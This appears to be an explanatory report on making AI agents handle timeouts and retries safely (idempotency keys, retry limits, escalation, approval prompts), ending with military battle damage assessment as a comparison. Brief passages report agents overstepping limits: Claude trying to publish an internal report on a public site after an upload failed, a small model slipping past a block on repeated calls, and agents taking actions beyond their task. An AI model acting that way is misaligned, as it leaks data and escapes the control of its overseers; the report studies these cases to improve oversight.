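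The contents of a request cannot show whether it is a repeat or a second purchase. The idempotency key has to come from something that identifies the intended purchase, such as an order number, and the harness should save the key before the first attempt. An agent buying two gift cards then uses a different key for each card and reuses that card's key on every retry.

### When a retry is justified

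A retry can turn out well by luck, so counting duplicates does not show whether the agent had good reason to retry. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, therefore score the decision separately from its result. Their rule is

*AdmitRetry(a; o, c) = ProtectedReplay(a, c) ∨ ∀w ∈ W(o, c): Terminal(w) ∧ EffectFree(w)*

An agent may retry an action in two cases. The first is when the service guarantees that the request's idempotency key will prevent a second effect. The second is when what the agent has seen and what the service guarantees together establish that the first attempt has ended, has had no effect and cannot have one later. An ordinary search that finds nothing meets neither condition.

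The researchers replay each decision in three situations that look the same to the agent.

| Agent's decision | Justified retry? | First attempt failed for good | First attempt is still running | First attempt worked but the read is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | Yes | One effect, task resolved | One effect, task resolved | One effect, task resolved |
| Retry with a different key | No | One effect, task resolved | Two effects | Two effects |
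| Wait, or leave the matter unresolved | Not a retry | No effect, unresolved | One effect, unresolved | One effect, unresolved |
| Stop and treat the task as complete | Not a retry | No effect | One effect, task resolved | One effect, task resolved |

Only a retry with the original key works in all three. An agent that always waits would also never cause a duplicate, but it would leave every task unresolved, even when it could safely retry.

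Liu and colleagues gave this decision to three OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, with reasoning switched off. The models worked on software development tasks, such as creating an issue or publishing a release. Their instructions explained the service's rules and gave the original key. Some versions also mentioned a second key, a decoy that offered no protection. When the prompt called the decoy a "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the original key in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the decoy in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. Luna reused the original key in 39 of 40 decisions when the same decoy was called an "Alternative key string", and in every decision when there was no decoy.

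Three more phrasings of each kind gave 27 of 120 against 113 of 120, so the result doesn't depend on one phrase. Sol and Terra chose correctly every time in the original test. The experiment shows that a weaker model can lose track of which key belongs to which request, but not how often this happens in practice, because the researchers planted the decoy. Real logs may well contain keys from other requests, which is another reason for the harness to keep the key rather than leave the choice to the model.

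When no key was available, Terra and the older GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often if "retry" came first in the list of actions. A company that relies on a model's judgement for such decisions should test the exact wording and order of options it plans to use.

### Conditions, status queries and undo

A *conditional write* is a request that takes effect only if the current state is the one the sender expects. In LIMBO, an agent can send a request that changes a ticket to "resolved" only if the ticket is still "open". If the request arrives twice, the service rejects the second copy because the ticket is already resolved. This also works for late commits, as long as both copies carry the condition and the service checks and changes the status in one step.

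The rejection can mislead an agent, because a "ticket is not open" error may mean that the agent's own earlier request succeeded. The protection also ends if somebody reopens the ticket, since a delayed copy of the request would then resolve it again. Some actions have no state to test. To send an email only if it has not already been sent, for example, an email service would have to keep a record of what it has sent, which amounts to a key.

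A *status query* checks what happened to a particular request. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed infrastructure for networks of agents, recommends that when a submission times out, the agent use the original request's ID to query its status before sending anything again. Unlike a list of charges, a status query can show that the request is still running, which would have stopped the agent in the timeline from charging twice.

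The service can only report on requests it has received, so if it does not recognise an ID, the request may be lost or still in transit. The service could cancel any unknown ID it is asked about and refuse the request if it arrives later. The agent could then safely send a new request. Status queries do little about redelivery, because an agent that has seen a success reply has no reason to ask.

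Other researchers borrow from database transactions, in which either every step takes effect or none does. Li lists several such systems for agents, including Atomix (Mohammadi and colleagues) and Cordon (Chen and colleagues), which carry out tool calls as transactions or compensate for them afterwards. Holding actions back until the whole plan is ready lets the agent abandon the plan before anything has happened. But when the system releases a held charge to an outside billing service, that request can still time out. The system then needs a key or a status query, unless the billing service takes part in the transaction.

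Compensation means reversing an unwanted action with another action, such as a refund. The system must first know that the unwanted action happened. If it looks for a duplicate charge while one request is still in flight, it finds nothing to refund. The refund can also time out. Retrying it is harmless in LIMBO because the billing service rejects a second refund of the same charge. A system that relies on compensation needs every reversing action to be safe to repeat.

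Some effects cannot be undone. The agent cannot recall an email, and deleting a post does not make people forget what they have read. Refunding a duplicate charge comes too late for a customer whose rent payment failed because that charge emptied the account.

An agent's own memory is easier to restore, but if software returns the agent to the point before a payment, the agent forgets the payment and may send it again. AgentRewind, another system on Li's list, restores the agent's memory and working files but treats calls to outside services as irreversible. When the agent reaches such a call again, AgentRewind replays the recorded result instead of making the call.

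### What the Model Context Protocol provides

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard from Anthropic. Under the July 2026 revision, a tool call contains the tool's name, its arguments and some general information about the client. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes no standard field for an idempotency key. A developer can still add a key as an ordinary argument, but its name and rules may differ between developers, so a harness cannot attach keys to every tool automatically.

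The protocol lets a server label a tool as idempotent, and a client should assume that an unlabelled tool is not. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, a client can use the label to judge that it is safe to retry after a failure. However, the label is only a hint, because a server can label a tool wrongly, and clients must not trust labels from untrusted servers. The post advises developers who need a guarantee to enforce it elsewhere.

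The July revision also changed what happens when a connection breaks. A client could previously reconnect and collect the messages it had missed, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists this feature as removed. The client must now resend the request with a new ID, so the server cannot use the ID to recognise the repeat. The server must treat the broken connection as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical, according to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP*. But the work may already have finished when the cancellation arrives, according to the page on cancellation (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A client that followed the resend rule literally could repeat a charge that had gone through.

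The change was made so that any of a company's machines can handle any request without remembering earlier ones. Under the Model Context Protocol proposal behind it, work that must survive a broken connection has to use *tasks*, an optional extension. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server can answer a tool call with a handle, which the client then uses to ask for the status and the final result. This kind of status query helps with late commits.

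The server decides for each request whether to create a task, so a client cannot require one for a payment. The task's handle arrives in the server's reply, which can get lost. The July revision removed the command for listing existing tasks, which a client might have used to find the task again. If the client instead chooses a key before the first attempt, it still has that key when the reply is lost.

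In May, the US National Security Agency warned in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that the protocol does not directly enforce idempotency and leaves it to the client side, where developers may implement it badly or overlook it. The protocol's July revision did not add an idempotency key. Li proposes three additions: a standard key argument for tools that are unsafe to repeat, a declared status query for every action that changes something, and published limits on how long requests can stay in flight and how long changes take to appear.

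### Better models or better tools?

There is good evidence for part of the view that this problem will fade as models improve. Where a read-back can show whether an action took effect, the strongest models already cause very few duplicates, without any change to the services. Millions of existing tools will not gain keys soon, so agents will have to work with tools that lack them. A careful model can also decline to retry. In Li's runs with late commits, agents that never sent the request again achieved exactly-once success in 99 percent of 84 cases.

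That last figure overstates the benefit of restraint, because the first request always went through eventually in those runs. If the request had been lost, the work would have stayed undone unless the agent found somebody to ask. Restraint also doesn't help with redelivery, which can happen even when the agent sends only one request.

Li estimated how far improvements on the agent's side could go by giving the guard perfect information. Exactly-once success was 80 percent when the guard had the exact state of every service, and 87 percent when it also had information about requests in flight. Redelivery to a tool without a key caused the duplicate in 95 percent of the 105 runs where that second version still had one. The ordinary guard, which has no such information, reached 99 percent success when every action had a key. These percentages depend on the mix of faults in the test, but no amount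 of information on the agent's side would remove the duplicates from redelivery.

Software beneath the model can also remove a stronger model's advantage. Li's retry layer, which resends requests without telling the model, reduced exactly-once success from 72 to 50 percent across four models. With the layer, GPT-6 Sol scored 51 percent and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, normally far behind, scored 48 percent. The layer had already sent the repeats by the time either model received an error.

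A key only works if the agent sends it on the first attempt and reuses it on the second, which Luna often failed to do when a decoy had a tempting name. A harness can handle most of this for the agent. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, keys without the guard reduced duplicates from 35–37 percent to zero in all four harnesses Li tried. But a key cannot stop an agent from taking the wrong action, such as refunding the wrong charge. It only prevents the agent from repeating that action.

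A company whose requests often arrive late or twice has to change its tools, whichever model it uses. Payments and messages are a sensible place to start, because a duplicate reaches a customer before anyone can undo it.

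## When should an agent stop or call a person instead of trying again?

An idempotency key makes a request safe to repeat, but repeating it may still be pointless, and many tools don't accept one. An agent therefore also needs a rule for when to stop. Without one, a single failure can start a loop that runs up costs, overloads a service or repeats an effect until somebody notices.

### How loops start and grow

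An agent's loop usually ends when the model decides the task is done, so the loop also needs a limit in case that never happens.

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for loops without such a limit. Their program traces the paths by which an agent's code can return to the same model or tool call, and checks whether a limit covers each path. It flagged 74 loops in 6,549 agent projects on GitHub, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was a retry without a limit.

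In one project, the code asks a model for a plan and tries to read it. If the plan is badly formatted, the code discards the error and asks again, as often as it takes. In a sample assistant from NVIDIA, the code responds to an empty answer by adding "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and calling the model again. The conversation gets longer each time, and the model has to read all of it. If it starts with *c* tokens (the word fragments that models process) and each round adds *m*, then the model reads a total over *n* rounds of

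*nc + m × n(n − 1)/2*

If an agent starts with 2,000 tokens, adds 500 per round, and processes the full context each time, ten rounds use 42,500 tokens in total. A hundred rounds use about 2.7 million, or about 63 times as many.

Common frameworks for building agents already let developers limit the number of rounds, but developers can leave the limit out or put it in the wrong place. A limit on one agent's turns does not stop an outer loop that keeps restarting that agent. Hou and colleagues read the code without running it, so they showed that these loops could continue indefinitely, not that they had. They also left out agents that stay within their limits but make no progress. Their 47 projects are under 1 percent of the total, but that share is a poor measure of how often agents get stuck.

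### Retries on top of retries

Several layers of software may retry the same request independently. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large services, gives an example with three layers above a database. Each layer makes up to four attempts, so a single user action can reach the database 4<sup>3</sup> = 64 times. The same can happen with an agent if the model calls a tool four times, the harness makes four attempts at each call, and the tool's network library makes four attempts at each of those. If a billing service carried out all 64 charges of 120 dollars and every reply got lost, the customer would pay 7,680 dollars.

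Isolated failures almost never lead to 64 attempts, but stacked retries add the most traffic during an outage, when the service is least able to handle it. If each attempt fails independently with probability *p*, the expected number of attempts is (1 − *p*<sup>64</sup>)/(1 − *p*). This is about 1.01 when 1 percent of attempts fail and about 10 in an outage where 90 percent fail. In the same outage, a single layer of four attempts would average about 3.4.

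Google's chapter shows how even simple retries can make an overload grow. A server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100 and rejects 100. Clients retry those 100 a second later, along with 10,100 new requests, so the server rejects 200, then 300. Reducing new traffic to 9,000 requests a second may not end the overload, because the server may be using much of its capacity on requests that will fail.

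The hidden retry layer that Li tested cut exactly-once success from 72 to 50 percent. It also cut the average run from 8.7 tool calls to 6.6 and from 1.7 simulated minutes to 0.7, so a company that tracked only speed and tool calls might have kept it.

Li also tested a layer that retried only after "too many requests" and "temporarily unavailable" errors, which in LIMBO mean that nothing ran. Exactly-once success stayed within one percentage point of its original level for all four models. A harness can therefore retry after these errors on its own, but it should pass timeouts and internal server errors to the model.

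### Why a model may repeat a call that has just failed

An error message should make a model less likely to repeat the call that caused it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found the opposite in six very small models, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Each test stopped a task at one point and used a call that was certain to fail there, such as one with a missing argument. Gumaan compared the probability that the model would write this call before the attempt with the probability after the call and its error had been added to the transcript:

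*G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)*

Here π is the probability the model assigns, *a* is the call, *C* is the conversation so far and *o* is the error message. *G* is positive if the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the call. The average was negative for all six models, so on average a failure made them more likely to repeat the call. Among four candidate calls, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 6 to 54 percent after the failure.

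Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral "Call recorded." to separate its effect from that of the call. Most of the increase in repeats remained, and the call's text accounted for 83 percent of the effect. The models were apparently copying text from the transcript. Shorter or more detailed error messages made no clear difference, but a message that quoted the failed call made a repeat more likely, as did each further failure.

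Gumaan then let one model with half a billion parameters work freely on 24 simulated office tasks, with up to six steps for each.

| What the harness did after a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeated an earlier failure (%) | Runs that ended in a loop (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 31 | 29 | 42 |
| Kept both, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24 | 17 | 58 |
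| Replaced the call with a short description of the failure | 16 | 8 | 33 |
| Kept both, but blocked the model from writing the same call | 8 | 12 | 42 |
| Deleted the call and the error | 80 | 67 | 33 |

Deleting the failure did worst because it returned the model to the situation where it had made the mistake. The model always chose its most probable output, so it usually made the same mistake again. The instruction's effect on repeats was small enough to be chance. Blocking the call reduced repeats but did not help the model solve more tasks. In one run, the model got around the block by adding pieces of the error message to the same failing call, and these altered calls were not counted as repeats.

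The effect weakened as models got larger within each family, and Gumaan tested no large models, so it may not apply to the strongest current agents. The failures were also all definite, whereas a timeout leaves the outcome unknown. If a harness deletes a timed-out charge from the transcript, it removes the only sign that the customer may have paid. Blocking the identical call would also prevent a safe repeat with the original key. A short note, such as "charge for this invoice sent once, outcome unknown", would avoid both problems.

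### Matching the response to the failure

The right response depends on whether the action could have taken effect and whether the same request could ever succeed.

| What the agent sees | What it can conclude | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Too many requests" or "temporarily unavailable" | Nothing ran, and a later attempt may work | Wait as long as the reply asks, then send the same request |
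| "Unavailable" again after several waits | Nothing ran, and the outage may last | Stop and report the action as not done |
| A missing field or a wrong file path | Nothing ran, and the same request will fail again | Correct the request, or stop if it cannot |
| A timeout or internal server error on a request with a key | The outcome is unknown, but a repeat is safe | Send the same request with the same key |
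| A timeout or internal server error on a request without a key | The outcome is unknown, and a repeat may duplicate the action | Read back after the documented lag; if the effect is missing, retry only if the first request can no longer take effect; otherwise ask a person |

An agent can't tell from the first error reply whether an outage will be brief or long, so even safe retries need a limit. The first three rows also depend on the service reporting its errors accurately.

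*ChromaFlow* (Mittal, 2026) describes how agents waste effort by retrying after errors that will not go away, such as a missing file or a command that always fails. A research agent answered 29 of 53 test questions correctly, and 27 after Mittal added more planning and recovery steps. The number of error traces in its logs rose from 62 to 141, and the estimated cost rose from $197 to $232. A difference of two questions could easily be chance, and retries were only part of what had changed. The study is better evidence that extra recovery steps can waste effort than that they reduce accuracy.

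### What limits can stop

Agents that retry should wait longer after each failure (*backoff*) and vary the wait randomly (*jitter*). If a thousand agents lose their connection together and all retry after exactly eight seconds, the recovering service gets a thousand requests at once. If each waits a random time between zero and eight seconds, it gets about 125 a second. A common rule is to choose the wait before retry *k* at random between 0 and *b* × 2<sup>*k*</sup> seconds, where *b* is a fixed base delay.

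A *retry budget* limits the total number of retries. Google gives the example of 60 a minute for one running program, after which the program doesn't retry further failures. *AGENTCOST04-BP03 Implement intelligent caching and failure handling for tool results*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends a budget for each agent session and an automatic cutoff, called a *circuit breaker*, when a tool's failure rate passes a threshold. Many circuit breakers later let through a trial request to see whether the service has recovered. For a billing service, this request should read data rather than charge someone.

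| Limit | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Backoff with jitter | Waves of simultaneous retries | A retry that duplicates an action after a longer wait |
| Retry budget | Large numbers of retries | The first unsafe retry, which is within the budget |
| Circuit breaker | New calls to a failing service | Requests already in flight |
| Spending cap | Unlimited bills for the model and tools | Cheap calls with expensive effects |
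| Detection of identical calls | Exact loops | Reworded repeats |

These limits contain the damage but don't show what happened. An agent that reaches its spending cap just after sending a charge still doesn't know whether the customer paid. The harness should save a list of actions with unknown outcomes before it ends the run, because otherwise nobody might follow up on them. A detector of identical calls also needs an exception for retries that use the original idempotency key.

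Some AWS advice needs care when an action changes something. AWS recommends switching to another tool when a cutoff applies, which works well for a weather forecast. But a second payment service has no record of a charge sent through the first, so it cannot detect a duplicate. AWS also recommends storing tool results and returning them when an agent repeats a call. A read-back must bypass this store, or the agent may get the list of charges from before it acted.

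Trying another route can also do more harm than repeating the same call. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive and Claude then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, blocked the attempt.

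In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent stops and a person takes over after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If no person is present, the program ends. The rule counts blocked actions however the agent words them, so it can catch an agent that keeps changing its approach. A harness could count unknown outcomes in a similar way but with a much lower threshold, since a single charge with an unknown outcome is reason enough to stop charging that invoice.

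### Asking a person

*Escalation*, handing an unresolved matter to a person, helps only if that person can find out or decide something that the agent cannot. LIMBO's operator knows whether each action took effect. But a clerk who checks the same empty list of charges as the agent learns nothing new. The clerk needs another source, such as the payment provider's log, or the authority to accept the risk of a double charge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that human oversight in general is meaningful only if people can independently see what is going on.

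The strong agents in LIMBO asked the operator in 87 percent of runs where they had no way to check what their actions had done. When they could check, they usually trusted an empty result.

Telling GPT-6 Sol that the guard would check before any identical retry made the model escalate less and duplicate more after late commits. It checked and then retried in 88 percent of runs, up from 59 percent. Li suggests that guards like this should attach keys without announcing it, or report that an outcome is unknown without promising to resolve it.

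Telling agents to escalate to a person did not make them do it more. With Li's written reliability rules, average operator time per run fell from 0.6 to 0.3 simulated minutes. The rules also told agents to check first, which may have made them trust the checks more.

Li also tested an operator who never answered. The duplicate rate was 26 percent in that case and 28 percent when the operator answered. With the guard, it was 34 percent in both cases. A person's answer may still be useful, because agents with the guard escalated in only 6 percent of runs, so answers could have affected few of them. A company still needs a rule for when nobody answers. For a payment, the safest rule is to leave the charge unresolved and keep it on a list.

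An escalation also needs a postcondition, preferably that a named person has accepted the case. Knight Capital's 97 unread emails showed that sending a message is not enough. The message can also time out, and if the agent sends it to two people, both may charge the customer by hand. Keeping one shared ticket for each unresolved action makes a double charge less likely.

For the 120-dollar charge, the ticket might contain the following.

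| Part of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent attempted | One charge of 120 dollars for invoice 1041, sent at 14:02 without an idempotency key |
| What it observed | A timeout after 30 seconds; no charge in the customer's list at 14:03 or 14:15 |
| What remains unknown | Whether the request got lost or is still in flight |
| What would be unsafe to repeat | Sending the charge again, through this or any other payment service |
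| What the person needs to do | Ask the payment provider whether it received the request |

The agent should not shorten this to "the charge failed", which the evidence does not support.

Research on approval prompts, which ask a person's permission before an action, also suggests that messages should describe the action's effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, a prompt had shown the user a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone.

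An agent can do other work while it waits for a person to answer. When a LinkedIn post timed out in one LIMBO run, GPT-6 Astra published the announcement on another platform, then looked for the missing post and asked the operator about it. After that, it opened the ticket and sent the email that the task required. An agent should hold back only the steps that depend on the answer, such as sending a receipt for a charge it hasn't confirmed.

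An agent should continue with an unresolved step only after an explicit, recorded decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds this practice on several major agent platforms. If the decision is to retry, the agent should first read the state again.

### Whether people read what agents ask

If agents ask too often, people may approve requests without reading them. The company then loses much of the benefit of automation and still has no real check on what the agents do.

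In an Anthropic test, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or rejected an agent's commands. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

Anthropic used these results to support making auto mode the default, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Fatigue also seems to be only part of the problem, since testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. Some may never have read the prompts carefully, and others may not have recognised the danger.

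People may approve too much even when they have chosen what to be asked about. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study of rules that users wrote for their own agents, agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond their task, and users had approved 133 of them when prompted.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to examine how often an agent should ask a reviewer who gets tired. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20 percent. After ℓ reviews, it is

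*r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))*

With a capacity of 25, sending all 125 test actions to the reviewer let through 57 percent of the dangerous ones, while sending only the riskiest 64 percent let through 42 percent. This result follows from the assumed curve, which Turan did not fit to data from real people. Sending 64 percent is also not a sensible target for ordinary work, because Turan classed two thirds of the test actions as dangerous.

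The case against asking before every action is therefore strong, but it applies less to asking about unresolved failures, which should be much rarer. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, one action in 10,000 ends in a timeout, and checks resolve half of the timeouts. A person who approved every action would make 1,000 decisions a day, while a person who was asked only about unresolved timeouts would make about one every 20 days. These frequencies are invented, and the studies of approval prompts did not test how carefully people handle unresolved failures. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of individual permission requests, which is some evidence that people pay more attention to larger questions. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach.

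Escalations become frequent during an outage. If a billing service fails while a hundred agents are sending charges, a hundred messages could overwhelm the person on duty. The harness could pause new charges and send one message listing the affected invoices. Once the service has recovered, the harness could look up each charge and leave only the unresolved ones for the person.

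## How do militaries establish what a strike did before striking again?

After bombing a bridge, an air force has to decide whether to send more aircraft. The crew may have seen an explosion, but that shows only that a bomb went off, and smoke hides the bridge. Enemy trucks will keep crossing if the bridge is still standing and nobody returns, but a second raid on a fallen bridge needlessly endangers another crew and the people living nearby. Militaries call their estimate of what a strike did to its target *battle damage assessment* (BDA).

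A damage estimate that is too high or too low can get people killed. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains in *Military Operations* (2004) that slow or inaccurate assessments lead forces to strike targets again, sometimes unnecessarily. They also leave ground troops unsure of what lies ahead, so soldiers may have to get close to the enemy to find out. American auditors and officers have reviewed damage assessment after several wars, so its failures are well documented.

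### Four questions about one strike

The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (CJCS), the country's highest-ranking military officer, sets out the current American method in *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (2021). The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Instructions*, an index of such documents, lists this version. The method divides combat assessment into four parts, which the table applies to an imaginary raid on a bridge.

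| Part | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Battle damage assessment | What did the strike do to the target? | One span has fallen and the road is closed |
| Collateral damage assessment | What else did it damage? | The blast broke a water main and a clinic's windows |
| Munitions effectiveness assessment | Did the weapons work as expected? | Two of the four bombs failed to explode |
| Re-attack recommendation | Should anyone strike again? | No, unless engineers start to repair the span |

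The first and third questions can have opposite answers. A bridge may fall even if half the bombs were duds, or stay standing even if every bomb worked. In the second case, an identical raid would probably fail again, much as an agent would fail again if it resent a request with the same field missing.

Collateral damage has become a larger part of damage assessment. Colonel James Diehl, who directed a Pentagon test of damage assessment, and the analyst Charles Sloan described this change after the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. *Battle Damage Assessment* (Diehl and Sloan, 2005) reports that analysts now devote considerable effort to estimating the risk to civilians and their property before a strike, as well as the damage afterwards. "What is not damaged may become as important as what is," they write. An analyst who examined only a targeted bridge, for example, would miss damage to a nearby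 clinic.

### Damage, function and the wider system

The Pentagon's test summary *Joint Battle Damage Assessment (JBDA)* lists three levels of battle damage assessment: physical, functional and target system damage. Analysts usually work through them in that order because a photograph of a collapsed roof may arrive within hours, while evidence that a factory has stopped production can take much longer.

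The levels can disagree. Suppose that a commander wants to silence an enemy radar and attacks the power plant that supplies it.

| What happened | How the plant looks from above | Does the plant produce power? | Does the radar work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb hit the office block | A collapsed roof and black smoke | Yes | Yes |
| A bomb hit the transformers | A few burn marks | No | Yes, on diesel generators |
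| The bomb missed, and the crews of both the plant and the radar fled | Intact | No | No |

The strike that achieved nothing produced the most dramatic picture. In the second row, an analyst who looks only at the roof will recommend another raid on a plant that is already out of action, while one who looks only at the plant's output will report success even though the radar is still running. The commander gets what he wanted only in the third row, where no bomb hit the plant.

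Analysts also have to estimate how long the damage will last. A power plant that will be out for six hours can look the same on the first evening as one that will be out for six months. If the radar it powers must stay off during a two-day operation, the decision to strike again depends on that estimate. An assessment can also become outdated, since a repair crew may restore the power the day after an analyst correctly reported that it was off.

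Each of these estimates needs its own level of confidence, because a single grade for the whole strike would hide how well the evidence supports each one. American reports use grades such as "possible", "probable" and "confirmed". A clear photograph may confirm that the transformers burned, but make it only probable that the plant has stopped and provide very little evidence about the radar.

### What to settle before the strike

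In the targeting cycle that GAO describes, the commander sets the objective and any limits, such as limits on civilian harm, before anyone attacks. The cycle ends with an assessment of the strike and of any need to attack again. That assessment can be only as precise as the objective. "Destroy the bridge" leaves unclear how much damage counts as destruction. Assessors can more easily check a postcondition such as "keep armoured vehicles from crossing for three days", because it specifies what to watch for and for how long.

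To collect this evidence, a planner must reserve a drone to film the approaches to the bridge at dusk, and analysts need a picture from before the raid for comparison. Diehl and Sloan describe constant competition for such equipment, because the aircraft and satellites that could inspect today's targets are also needed to find tomorrow's. If planners wait until after the strike to arrange the assessment, the sensors may already be somewhere else.

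Planners also need to know which decision an assessment is for, because even a thorough one is useless if it arrives too late for that decision. A declassified after-action note on GulfLINK (1996), a Defense Department site for records of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes assessments for immediate decisions about striking again from longer-term estimates of what the enemy can still do. The assessment centre for that war concentrated on the longer-term estimates and did not support decisions about second strikes.

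Good criteria can also be too slow to use. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders tried to judge their attacks by the effects on Iraqi forces as a whole. This can prevent unnecessary strikes, since raids on nearby targets may persuade troops to abandon a site before it is bombed. But GAO reports that when operations moved faster than analysts could assess such effects, commanders went back to counting destroyed targets. An analyst can count a wreck after a single look, but the count does not show whether the enemy has stopped fighting.

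### The 1991 air campaign

The Gulf War's air campaign lasted 43 days and included about 40,000 attack flights. Diehl and Sloan note that the Pentagon's own report to Congress found damage assessment "slow and inadequate" and especially difficult for decisions about second strikes.

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996) compares what the coalition dropped with what analysts said it hit. The audit took more than three years and drew on a database of strikes covering 862 targets, damage reports from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and interviews with more than 100 pilots. The pilots said that clouds, smoke and even high humidity seriously degraded their sensors. They also said they could not tell whether a target was a tank or a truck, or whether it was already destroyed.

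On average, targets that analysts judged successfully destroyed had received more than 11 tons of guided bombs and missiles and 44 tons of unguided ones. Targets where the attacks had not fully met their objectives had received even more. GAO attributes these quantities to inaccurate bombing from medium and high altitude and to missing damage assessments, but could not say how much of the tonnage each explained. Some targets also needed several hits, so bombs beyond the first were not necessarily wasted.

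A needless second strike could be expensive. Guided weapons made up 8 percent of the tonnage but 84 percent of the cost, so a ton of them cost about 60 times as much as a ton of unguided bombs:

*(84 / 8) / (16 / 92) ≈ 60*

GAO found that analysts had assessed damage on only 41 percent of the strategic targets it examined, and concluded that this may have led to unnecessary extra strikes. When commanders didn't know whether a target had survived, they could hit it again to raise the odds that it was destroyed.

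The damage reports also could not separate the effects of two kinds of aircraft that had bombed the same target. An analyst might know that a bunker no longer worked without knowing which bomb had stopped it. That is enough to decide whether to bomb the bunker again, but it is little help in choosing a weapon for the next one.

Those with a stake in the results tended to describe them favorably. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that many postwar claims by the Pentagon and manufacturers about stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and laser-guided bombs were overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the best data or impossible to verify. It also found that several major targets were damaged less than a Pentagon report to Congress had suggested. GAO's auditors had a less obvious reason to exaggerate the weapons' performance, but they relied on the military's own records, so gaps in those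 records also limited their analysis.

### Counting tanks in Kosovo

In 1999, NATO bombed Serbian forces for 78 days without a large ground force that could inspect the wrecks. Pilots flew high to stay out of reach of air defences, which made some targets harder to identify. The Serbs took advantage of this by building fake tanks from milk cartons and fake artillery from stovepipes, according to GAO.

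A decoy can make a strike assessment wrong even when every observation is accurate. If a pilot aims at a decoy tank and hits it, the cockpit camera records the explosion and a later photograph shows wreckage, so analysts wrongly count a tank as destroyed. More pictures of the wreckage would add little unless they were sharp enough to show what it was made of.

NATO's September 1999 review counted hundreds of successful strikes on vehicles and guns. In May 2000, Newsweek reported that US Air Force investigators who searched the ground had found far fewer wrecks.

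| Type of target | Successful strikes in NATO's review | Wrecks found, according to Newsweek | Wrecks as a share of strikes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 93 | 14 | 15 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 153 | 18 | 12 |
| Artillery and mortars | 389 | 20 | 5 |

Neither column is a true count. NATO's figures could include decoys and vehicles that survived a hit. The search could miss vehicles that the Serbs had towed away, which is partly why NATO officers stood by their numbers. An inspector who arrives late may find no sign of a successful strike because the enemy has removed or repaired what was hit. A database check can instead come too early, before a recent change appears.

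Doubts about the count also affect any comparison between wars. GAO reported that the share of attacks that damaged or destroyed their target rose from Kosovo to Afghanistan by 12 percentage points for fixed targets and 21 for mobile ones. Pentagon officials agreed that accuracy had improved but said that terrain, the mix of targets and commanders' limits on collateral damage could also influence the figures. If assessors credited more false hits in Kosovo than in Afghanistan, the real improvement was larger than the reported one.

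### Faster strikes, slower answers

About 8 percent of the weapons used in the 1991 Gulf War were guided, compared with 68 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Better weapons and communications let forces find and attack targets faster, but the staff who assessed the damage could not keep up.

US Central Command, which ran the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, normally had three to five people assigned to damage assessment. It raised this to about 60 for the fighting, a fraction of its estimated need. Many of the newcomers had no training, because the military had no career specialty in damage assessment and no complete record of who had taken the courses. Crews in Afghanistan reported mission results in at least 23 formats, which staff had to reconcile by hand. GAO found that the assessments in Iraq did not give commanders the information they needed.

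The Pentagon had set up a test programme in August 2000 to find out what was going wrong. Diehl and Sloan's team watched staff at work during a large military exercise in South Korea in 2002, tested remedies there the following year and collected data from both wars. Many of the delays they describe had causes other than difficulty seeing the target.

In the 2002 exercise, one set of computers used the 1998 version of the standard message format and another used the 2000 version, so reports of completed missions piled up for 24 hours until somebody found a workaround. Other assessments took up to four hours to appear on the website where commanders looked for them. The results were spread across several systems that did not exchange data, so a commander could lack an answer that an analyst elsewhere already had.

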